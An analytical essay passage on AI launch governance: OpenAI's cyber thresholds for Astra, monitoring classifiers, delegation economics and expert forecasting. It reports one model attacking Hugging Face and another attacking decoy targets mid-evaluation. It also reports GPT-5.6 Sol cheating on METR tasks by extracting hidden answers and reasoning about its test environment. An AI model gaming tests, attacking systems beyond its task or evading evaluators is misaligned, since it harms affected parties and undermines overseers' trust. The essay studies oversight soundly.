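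The new condition is also harder to apply than the old one, because someone has to judge how far ahead Anthropic is of companies whose unreleased models it can't test. Evaluators have no special skill at this, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability was the first to come into force at its highest level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI had already begun to tighten security during the model's development.

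OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives enough detail to follow the rule from definition to action. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra had crossed the rule's threshold.

1. **Definition.** A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.
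2. **Measurement.** Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test's contents had leaked into the training data, so it built another from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra discovered two further flaws and used them. In assessments that experts led, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.
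3. **Finding.** OpenAI judged from all of this that Astra met the threshold. The words "many" and "well-defended" left room for judgment, so the experts' opinion mattered as well as the scores.
4. **Required action.** OpenAI had to protect against people misusing the model, and against the model doing harm that nobody had asked for, both during development and before release.
5. **Decision.** OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It would release Astra but limit the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

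OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published that day, lists stricter isolation of the model inside the company and encryption of its checkpoints among the most important protections.

The threshold seems to have had some effect. OpenAI restricted work on Astra when it only suspected that the model was Critical, which is the early caution that advocates of such rules hope for, and it held back parts of Astra's development and release. But it is hard to credit the threshold with all of this, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the stronger safeguards. The company would presumably have tightened its training after that attack even without a framework.

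The last step also differs from a flight rule. A controller who lost all telemetry early in the final descent had only one option. OpenAI's framework permits the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI decides whether they are. It published some evidence for its judgment. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to trick models into helping with attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But the framework did not set a required percentage in advance.

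Astra's monitoring system is much more like a flight rule. Classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort behaviour into permitted and suspect, check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorized. OpenAI's staff decided slowly what should trigger the system, which then acts faster than any person could. If it interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops. OpenAI accepted some false alarms in advance. It warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

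### What nobody planned for

Weick and Sutcliffe argue in *Managing the Unexpected* that people with a plan look for signs that it is working and explain away signs that it isn't. They also argue that prepared responses repeat what worked before, which leaves people with little to offer when something new happens. On this view, a developer with a list of thresholds will watch those thresholds and miss whatever is not on the list.

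The Hugging Face attack fits this worry fairly well. The attack came from an unreleased model other than Astra, which was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the framework's requirement for safeguards during development had not yet taken effect.

Defenders of rules can answer that controllers who spend months writing them learn their systems well enough to cope when no rule applies, as happened on Apollo 12. Lightning struck the spacecraft 36.5 seconds after lift-off, disconnecting its fuel cells and garbling most of the readings in mission control. John Aaron, the controller responsible for the electrical system, asked the crew to switch to backup signal-processing equipment, which restored the readings. He then saw that the fuel cells were off line and had the crew reset them. All three were working again within three minutes of lift-off. Kranz and Covington attributed the quick recovery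 to planning and training rather than luck.

But that case also involved deference to expertise, since the solution came from the one person who understood the readings and the crew did what he asked. Planning and deference worked together there, so the choice between them may be less stark than Weick and Sutcliffe's warning implies. Keyser makes a similar point about the 20 percent of problems that had no prepared answer. Controllers solved them with the same logic that had produced the rules, though he thought this less desirable because there was no time to test the solution.

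Kranz and Covington thought their method would work in any field where people can "visualize malfunctions, document solutions, and rehearse the resulting actions." An AI developer can do some of this. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which the attack happened and added decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 percent of the tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a good way to rehearse a malfunction that has already occurred, but it is much harder to rehearse one that nobody has thought of, and a new model may fail in ways that no earlier model could have.

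### Thresholds that tests cannot settle

A rule needs a condition that people can check, and Anthropic has found this difficult. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The next year it had similar trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, and OpenAI's first announcement about Astra used almost the same words. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change, so better tests may not arrive in time.

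The usual reply is to act before the evidence is conclusive. Suppose a company measures a model's hacking ability on a scale where 100 marks the danger point, and its measurements are normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company could require safeguards for models that score at least 100, or for those that score at least 85.

| Safeguards required at a score of | Dangerous model (true value 105) escapes them | Safe model (true value 90) gets them needlessly |
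|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 31% | 16% |
| 85 or more | 2% | 69% |

The lower trigger catches nearly every dangerous model, but it also imposes safeguards on most of the safe models that come close to being dangerous. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive the safeguards are. A month of extra monitoring causes little enough disruption to justify many false alarms. A long pause in training does not, and an executive who expects the alarm to be false will be tempted to dispute it.

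Under the shuttle criteria, NASA would hold or scrub a launch if a simulation put the chance that an explosion would kill someone above one in 100,000. If the chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a million, the range commander had to evaluate the case. An AI developer could likewise fix the response at both ends of its scale and leave the cases in between to an accountable decision-maker. This reflects uncertainty better than a single threshold does, though in 2026 the difficult cases have mostly been in the middle.

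### Rules that their author can rewrite

Companies wrote these rules for themselves and can change them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Most of the framework dated from 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to update it. The timing is still uncomfortable because a company has the strongest motive to change a threshold when a model is about to cross it, which is also when the threshold matters most.

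NASA also revised its rules often. The *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007), written for a single shuttle flight, includes changes to about forty rules in less than five months. A rule in the annex could override the general rule books as a waiver for that flight. Procedures kept these changes in check. Each change had a numbered request, the responsible authorities approved the flight's rules beforehand, and users had to verify that they had the correct version. For Apollo 11, any change that affected safety needed the mission director's approval once the final rehearsals had begun. These procedures don't guarantee good judgment, as the thousands of waivers in force before the Columbia accident show, but they require someone other than the person who wants a change to agree to it.

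A developer could adopt a similar practice by freezing its thresholds once it starts training a model that might cross them, or by having an outside body approve exceptions. The law requires less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A company can therefore change a rule a week before it would apply, release the model, and publish its justification afterwards.

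## Does the case for deference end when there is time to ask?

Economists who study decisions inside firms see haste as one reason to let the expert decide, but they have found other reasons that remain when there is plenty of time. If haste were the only reason, deference would have no place in a launch decision, because an executive with a month to spare can hear the experts and then choose for herself.

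### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

The person with the right to decide often lacks the knowledge to decide well. Jensen and Meckling (1992) point out in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that a firm can fix this by moving the knowledge to the person who decides, or by moving the decision to the person who knows. The better choice depends on how hard the knowledge is to pass on. A price is easy to pass on, but an operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine is not. They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook does not transfer the physics. Absorbing knowledge also takes time, and for some decisions the opportunity is lost in the delay.

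Tempo therefore matters because it makes passing knowledge to the decision-maker riskier. On a flight deck, the delay could mean losing an aircraft, so the person with the knowledge decides instead. With a month to go before a launch, the risk is far lower, but some of it doesn't depend on how much time there is.

Part of the cost of passing on expert knowledge comes from not knowing which detail will matter. An evaluator who has spent weeks with a model may have noticed fifty strange things about it without being able to tell which is the early sign of trouble. After an accident, it often seems that a single sentence to the right person would have prevented it, but Jensen and Meckling argue that the relevant cost is that of passing on all fifty observations.

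Summaries lose knowledge too. Jensen and Meckling borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's example of empty space on cargo ships. A total of that space leaves out what a shipper needs to know, which is where each ship is and when. OpenAI's figure that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to misuse it is a total of this kind. An executive can read it quickly but won't learn from it what the other 8.5 percent had in common, which a tester may know.

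Some of the knowledge is already at the top. Jensen and Meckling note that chief executives may often know most about a firm's strategic position. They also describe bringing a new product to market as a particularly hard case, because it requires combining what marketing, manufacturing and research staff each know. A model launch is much the same. If the evaluator decided it, somebody would have to teach her the legal and commercial side, which would also be slow. Jensen and Meckling would place each decision at the level where the combined cost of poor information and diverging aims is lowest, which need not be the bottom even when the people there know the machine best.

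Even with a month before a launch, an executive may have only one free hour to think about it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish the right to decide from effective control over the decision. Urgency gives subordinates more effective control, and so does overload, because an overloaded manager has to accept what her staff recommend.

### What a delay is worth

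Companies can often make time by postponing a decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, explained why waiting can be valuable when a step cannot be undone. A government that leaves a wilderness alone can still develop it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has developed it. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, it has an additional reason to wait.

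Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, and that there is a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it today has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so an executive who had to choose today would release it. If she waits for a test that settles the question, she will release the model only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, minus the loss from the delay. Waiting is better as long as that loss is less than 5.

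The figure changes with the circumstances:

- If the chance of harm is only 1 percent, waiting gains just 1. It gains most, about 9.1, when the chance is one in eleven, because releasing today is then worth exactly nothing.
- If the test misses 20 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones, waiting gains about 3.
- If the company can withdraw the model quickly, so that an unsafe release costs 20 instead of 100, waiting for the perfect test gains only 1. A developer about to publish a model's weights therefore has more reason to wait than one that will host the model itself.

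Delaying a launch for a test is not worthwhile if the test reveals nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise finds no benefit in waiting when nobody can resolve the ignorance, and adds that the size of the gain from waiting is an empirical question. A company that postpones a launch for a month should be able to name the result it is waiting for.

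During an anomaly, waiting adds to the loss. Suppose a model in training has begun sending data to an outside server, and each minute of delay adds a loss of 0.5. The engineer on call would choose the wrong response one time in five, and a wrong response adds a loss of 10, so her expected loss is 2 if she acts at once. Consulting a director would cut the chance of error to one in twenty but take fifteen minutes, which brings the expected loss to 8, with 0.5 from error and 7.5 from delay. She should ask only if she can get an answer in less than three minutes.

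The engineer can often stop the run first and ask afterwards. Stopping ends the damage within the run, and the company can then take days to decide whether to resume. This is a good reason to let her halt the run even if she has no say in restarting it. Stopping does not help with damage that continues outside the run, for instance if the model has already passed on a password.

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning shows when to wait, but not who should decide afterward. An evaluator and an executive who agreed on the odds and the stakes would make the same decision. It is harder to settle who should decide when they disagree about the stakes and only the evaluator has seen the results.

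### Experts who want something different

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, gave an argument for deference that does not depend on haste. An expert whose aims differ from the executive's will distort what she reports, so the executive may do better to let the expert decide than to decide after asking her.

The usual illustration is a simple model of financial advice from Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000). Applied to an AI company, it could concern how strict an AI model's safeguards should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The executive's ideal level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. The evaluator knows that level but wants safeguards stricter by an amount *b*. The executive's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the executive's ideal level.

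If the evaluator decides, the safeguards are always too strict by *b*, so the loss is *b*². When *b* is 0.1, that is 0.010.

If the executive asks and then decides, she cannot take the answer literally. An evaluator who wants a level 0.1 higher than she does would say 0.3 after finding that the right level was 0.2. The executive would learn to subtract 0.1, so the evaluator would say 0.4, and so on. Only vague reports remain believable. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the expert in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

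When *b* is 0.1, the most informative report available is whether the right level is below or above 0.3. The executive then picks the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An evaluator who found that the right level was exactly 0.3 would want 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she would be indifferent between the two reports. She prefers to say "high" if she finds a higher level and "low" if she finds a lower one, so she reports truthfully. The executive's expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12, or about 0.031, which is about three times the expected loss from delegating. If the right level is 0.9, an evaluator in charge picks 1.0, while an executive who asks picks 0.65.

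The table gives the executive's expected loss for different values of *b*. In the third column, the evaluator decides subject to a cap of 1 − *b*, which Ottaviani identifies as the best limit in this model.

| Evaluator's bias (*b*) | Evaluator decides | Evaluator decides, up to a cap | Executive asks, then decides | Executive decides uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.083 |
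| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Ottaviani shows that in this model the executive does better to delegate than to ask whenever she could learn anything by asking. Once *b* reaches 0.25, she learns nothing from the evaluator's reports, but until about 0.289 she still does better to delegate than to guess. At 0.3 the evaluator's aims are too far from hers, and she should make the decision herself. The calculation does not depend on time. Another month of meetings would not help her, because the evaluator would have the same reason to slant the answers at each one.

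Dessein finds more generally that the executive should delegate unless the conflict of aims is large relative to her uncertainty. An executive who learns more can therefore have reason to decide for herself. If she already knew that the right level lay within a band 0.3 wide, she would lose 0.0075 by choosing the middle, which is less than the 0.010 she loses by delegating to an evaluator with a bias of 0.1. Cohen's wartime leaders were in effect narrowing the band when they questioned their generals about military detail.

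The cap resembles a pre-set rule, because the company fixes the limits and the expert chooses within them. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study an executive who keeps the decision but rules out some options before she hears the report. The expert then reports more precisely, and the executive can do better than if she delegated the decision. But once she knows more, she will want to change any of the options she has left herself. She gains only if the expert believes she will keep to those options, and Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause shows how hard such a promise can be to keep.

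In these models, the executive's aims are also the standard, and any departure from them counts as bias. That assumption is harder to accept for an AI launch, where most of the people at risk are outside the company. Suppose the evaluator wants exactly the safeguards the public would want, and the executive wants them looser by 0.1. The public then loses nothing if the executive delegates the decision, but loses 0.041 if the executive asks the evaluator and then decides. Of that loss, 0.031 comes from vague reports and 0.010 from the difference between the executive's target and the public's. Somebody has to settle whose aims should count before the models can compare ways of organizing a decision.

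### A release is a yes-or-no choice

A release usually either goes ahead or doesn't, though its safeguards can be a little stricter or looser. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that having only two options removes much of the advantage of delegating. Asking an expert then gives the same result as delegating to her if her advice is informative, and a better one if it isn't.

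Suppose the only expert on the earlier release, with its 5 percent chance of harm, is a head of product who values a safe launch at 20, while the executive values it at 10. The head of product gets a test reading between 0 and 1, and high readings are more likely if the model is safe. In the simplest version of their model, she would release at any reading above 0.21, while the executive would want at least 0.34. If the head of product decides, the release is worth 5.95 to the executive, compared with 6.22 if they had the same aims and 4.5 with no advice. If the executive asks for advice instead, she hears only yes or no. The executive's best response is to follow that advice, so she gets 5.95 again.

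The same method works for an evaluator who is more cautious than the executive. If she counts the harm from an unsafe release as three times as bad as the executive does, the executive should still follow her advice, which is worth 5.19 to her. If she counts it as five times as bad, she objects so often that the executive does better to ignore her and release the model. Her advice stops being worth following at a little over four times. Safety staff who object to nearly everything can therefore lose influence even with an executive who listens in good faith, although they may be right by the public's standards.

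Garfagnini and colleagues also find that asking works better than delegating when the executive has information of her own, as she nearly always does at a launch. Asking also works better than a vote in which both must agree, because a person whose yes takes effect only if someone else also says yes has less reason to be careful. A company that gives several reviewers a veto runs the same risk, since each may pass a doubtful model expecting another to stop it.

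Economists disagree about the opposite arrangement, in which the expert proposes and the executive can refuse, as OpenAI's leadership can with the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Dessein found that keeping such a veto usually leaves the executive worse off than delegating outright, unless their aims conflict to an extreme degree. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, because the possibility of refusal can deter the expert from proposing poor projects.

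When the decision is when to launch, the case for deference depends on whether the expert prefers to act earlier or later than the executive. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, find that an expert who prefers to act later often reveals everything they know, and that the executive should then keep the decision. By the time such an expert recommends acting, the executive's own preferred date has passed and she cannot go back to it, so she has no reason to wait. An expert who prefers to act earlier reveals only part of what they know, and delegating to that expert can help if the bias is small. In an earlier version of the paper, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) concluded that a firm should never delegate plant closures but might sensibly delegate product launches.

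Taken literally, this would give the product team, rather than the safety team, authority over the date of an AI launch. That is a poor guide for a developer, because the model has only one expert, while a developer can hear from both teams. The executive's preferred date also again counts as the right one. The model does suggest that the executive may be able to learn what cautious evaluators know without giving them authority over the date.

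### Evidence the executive can check

All these models assume that the executive has to take the expert's word, except for what she can infer from a date passing. If she can check the evidence herself, the argument for delegating mostly disappears.

Suppose the evaluator who wants stricter safeguards has a test result that proves the right level, which she can show or withhold but can't forge. If the executive responds to silence by choosing 0.5, an evaluator whose result is above 0.5 is better off showing it. Silence then suggests a result below 0.5, so the executive lowers that choice to 0.25, and everyone with a result above 0.25 now wants to show it. The same reasoning repeats until silence can only mean the lowest possible result. The executive therefore learns the right level and chooses it, and loses nothing however large the evaluator's bias is.

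This depends on the executive knowing that a result exists. Suppose a launch team always wants looser safeguards, and its test yields no result one time in five. If the team reports nothing, the executive can't tell whether the test failed or the team is hiding the result, and the best response is to set safeguards at about 0.69. The team will hide the most alarming results, those above that level. A company can reduce this problem by requiring teams to register each test before they run it, which makes a missing result easy to notice.

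People can also control when they disclose evidence. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* considers an expert who gradually learns something relevant to a step that a decision-maker can take at any time. For example, a company may be running clinical trials on a drug that a regulator could approve. If the expert wants the step taken early, she discloses at once. If she wants a delay, she can promise to disclose everything later, but that promise is credible only if her bias is small. Otherwise, she may release information bit by bit. An executive might therefore suspect a safety team of timing its disclosures if its worrying results always arrive the week before a launch, though slow tests would produce the same pattern.

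Checking also takes time. *Why a Group Needs a Leader* (Dessein 2007) models committees whose members first make claims without proof, then spend time on discussions that verify them. Verifying claims may be the most useful thing an AI developer can do with a month before a launch. More meetings won't make an evaluator's opinion easier to check, but a colleague could use the month to repeat her experiment.

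How much an executive can check also depends on what the expert has found. An evaluator who has found a way to make the model break out of its test environment can demonstrate it. If the evaluator has found nothing, the executive can only review how thorough the search was and judge whether it was enough. Safety cases are an attempt to make claims about the absence of danger reviewable too. An executive can therefore usually keep a decision that depends on a demonstrated danger, with little loss. When the decision depends on the absence of danger, the executive relies much more on the evaluator's judgment, and the argument for letting the evaluator withhold approval is stronger.

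### What a developer could measure

A developer could test whether knowledge reaches senior leadership by asking evaluators and the briefed executive to write down separately, before each launch, how likely they think certain events are, such as a serious jailbreak within thirty days. Because there are few launches a year, it would need to ask many such questions before each one. If the executive's forecasts turn out as accurate as the evaluators', the briefing has worked.

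The company could measure the gap in aims by giving evaluators and executives the same invented cases and asking how large a chance of harm they would accept for a stated benefit. They should answer before any real results arrive, because afterwards it is hard to tell a difference in values from a difference in knowledge. The company could also give the cases to outsiders, whose answers would suggest which group has the more unusual view.

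To test whether others can verify the evaluators' conclusion, a second team could read the written evidence without seeing that conclusion and check whether it reaches the same one. The company should also record the downsides of each postponement and whether the extra testing changed the decision. If extra testing almost never changes the decision, the company is either testing the wrong things or delaying launches that were never in doubt.

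If an executive can forecast as well as her evaluators once she has been briefed, she has little reason to hand over the decision. If she forecasts much worse and a second team cannot reconstruct the evaluators' conclusions, more time will help her only if someone uses it to produce evidence she can check. Otherwise, even with weeks to decide, she has to choose between trusting the evaluators and relying on her own guess, much as an officer on the flight deck does.

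## Do AI experts know enough about launches to be deferred to?

An officer on a flight deck has good reason to trust the deck chief, who has seen many landings and found out within seconds how each one ended. Nobody at an AI company has that kind of experience with launches. Evaluators know things about a model that the executive doesn't, but it is much less clear that they know whether releasing it will hurt people, which is her main question.

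### When an expert's judgment deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about experts, but they report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, imagined how it would go, and carried it out if they saw no problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he stayed sure that he could tell who would do well even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

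In their view, an expert's intuition is a form of recognition, much like noticing that a friend looks tired. It deserves trust only if the environment offers reliable cues to what will happen next and the expert has learned those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, but a share price gives no public sign that it is about to fall, because traders would already have acted on it. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition that isn't based on skill.

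Radar controllers seem to meet both conditions, though Kahneman and Klein don't discuss them. Aircraft fly at known speeds on assigned headings, so two converging tracks on the screen mean the same thing today as they did last year. A controller gives instructions all day and sees within minutes whether each one kept the aircraft apart.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that researchers had disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Some had studied judgments about human behaviour, as in clinical psychology, and others had studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. He sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Kahneman and Klein report that his good performers include livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel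 selectors and intelligence analysts did poorly.

Nurses, physicians and auditors are on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule among professionals. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

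These conditions apply to intuition, and an evaluator who has a month can analyse the evidence instead. But she still needs feedback, because without it she never finds out which of her methods work.

### Reading tests and forecasting harm

Launch experts, too, are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An evaluator who tries to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent gets its answer in seconds, can have a chemist check it, and can try again with a different prompt. After some months of this, she may well recognize trouble before she can explain it, as some of OpenAI's testers apparently did before an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

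Estimating the chance that someone will use the released model to help carry out a poisoning is a different task. That chance depends on who wants to poison people, what else they lack, and whether the police notice. In most years there will be no attack, whatever she predicted, and if there is one, people may never learn whether the model contributed.

Kahneman and Klein write that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, while the feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." Kahneman thinks this makes them overconfident. An AI company could easily become overconfident in its evaluators in the same way. A tester who is very good at getting past safeguards will sound convincing when she forecasts what criminals will do, even though she has had almost no practice at making such forecasts.

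Experts also disagree about what test results imply for the real world, as METR (2025) noted about tests of whether AI can do AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, what they would expect to follow from various hypothetical results.

### When the test itself is hard to read

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

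| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

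So quick feedback doesn't always make a test easy to interpret. The evaluators could see the cheating and could probably agree about what the model had done on each task, but they could not work out a single figure for what it was able to do.

A model that behaves differently during tests creates a worse problem. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments whose feedback teaches people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein give his example of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. Evaluators of such a model would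 grow more confident with each clean result, even though the model was hiding its faults.

### How experts' forecasts have turned out

We have better evidence about forecasts of what models can do than about forecasts of the harm they cause. Capability forecasts matter most for training decisions, because nobody can test the model yet.

Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI specialists to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The forecast was far too low, but a reader commented below the post that the test had only 15 hard problems, so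 the model had solved five.

The same thing nearly happened again in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task that a model could complete 80 percent of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

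In a larger comparison that began in 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On four AI questions, about three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, domain experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

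None of those questions was about harm from a launch. The closest evidence comes from a trial of whether language models help novices with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from the summer of 2025, a few of which lacked their biosecurity safeguards. Before anyone knew the results, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of how many novices would complete all three tasks, which they report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

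| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about laboratory work were the least accurate. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the result noisy, though the ranking held in more than 75 percent of their resampled data. Virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Later models are more capable, so a model released today may help more than the trial found.

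Experts in these studies underestimated how soon models would do well on tests but overestimated how much the models would help a person with laboratory work. A company therefore can't correct for its experts' mistakes by always assuming the risk is higher than they think, or always assuming it is lower.

Forecasts of harm itself are almost impossible to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

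Suppose one expert continues to put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent. The chance of ten years without one would be 97 percent if the first is right and 86 percent if the second is right, so a quiet decade would hardly favour either. It would take about 250 quiet years to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one.

### What happened with GPT-2

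In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, because of the harm it forecast. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications." A forum thread from the time, *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, quotes the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

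OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks and benefits. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* adds that OpenAI planned to use what it learned from the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones.

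Some questions had answers within months. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, and 6.72 and 6.91 for the two larger versions. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone.

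On the harm itself, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. It wrote this as it released the full model, so it had only seen what people did with the smaller ones. There are several possible explanations:

- The fear was mistaken, at least for a model this weak.
- The staged release worked, by giving others time to prepare or by persuading them to hold back their own models.
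- People did misuse the model, and nobody noticed.

OpenAI's observations fit all three. OpenAI said that by August 2019 it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which makes it less likely that the company's caution alone prevented misuse. But nobody had yet published a full-size model, and two other developers had adopted staged releases.

It is unfair to cite GPT-2 as proof that safety experts raise false alarms. OpenAI's experts identified a way the model could be misused, and the Middlebury tests showed that it was possible. But the experts didn't say how often it would happen or by when, so nobody could later check whether they were right. In August the company said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan, but it didn't say how much misuse would be enough.

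Critics thought OpenAI had made too much of its staged release. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also released a language model in stages, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted," MIT Technology Review reported. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the magazine that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, such examples would be practice, but a single case with ambiguous feedback provides little of it.

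### Why weak expertise does not favour rank

Even if evaluators can't forecast harm well, an executive may do no better by relying on her own judgment, because she faces the same shortage of feedback. She has probably approved no more launches than her evaluators have tested, and the results she hears about soonest are sales and press coverage, which may make her a better judge of products than of harm. Kahneman and Klein observe that business books celebrate leaders who followed their gut feelings, and that many of these successes owe more to luck than to genius. Their remark isn't based on a test of executives against experts, and direct evidence on launches seems to be lacking.

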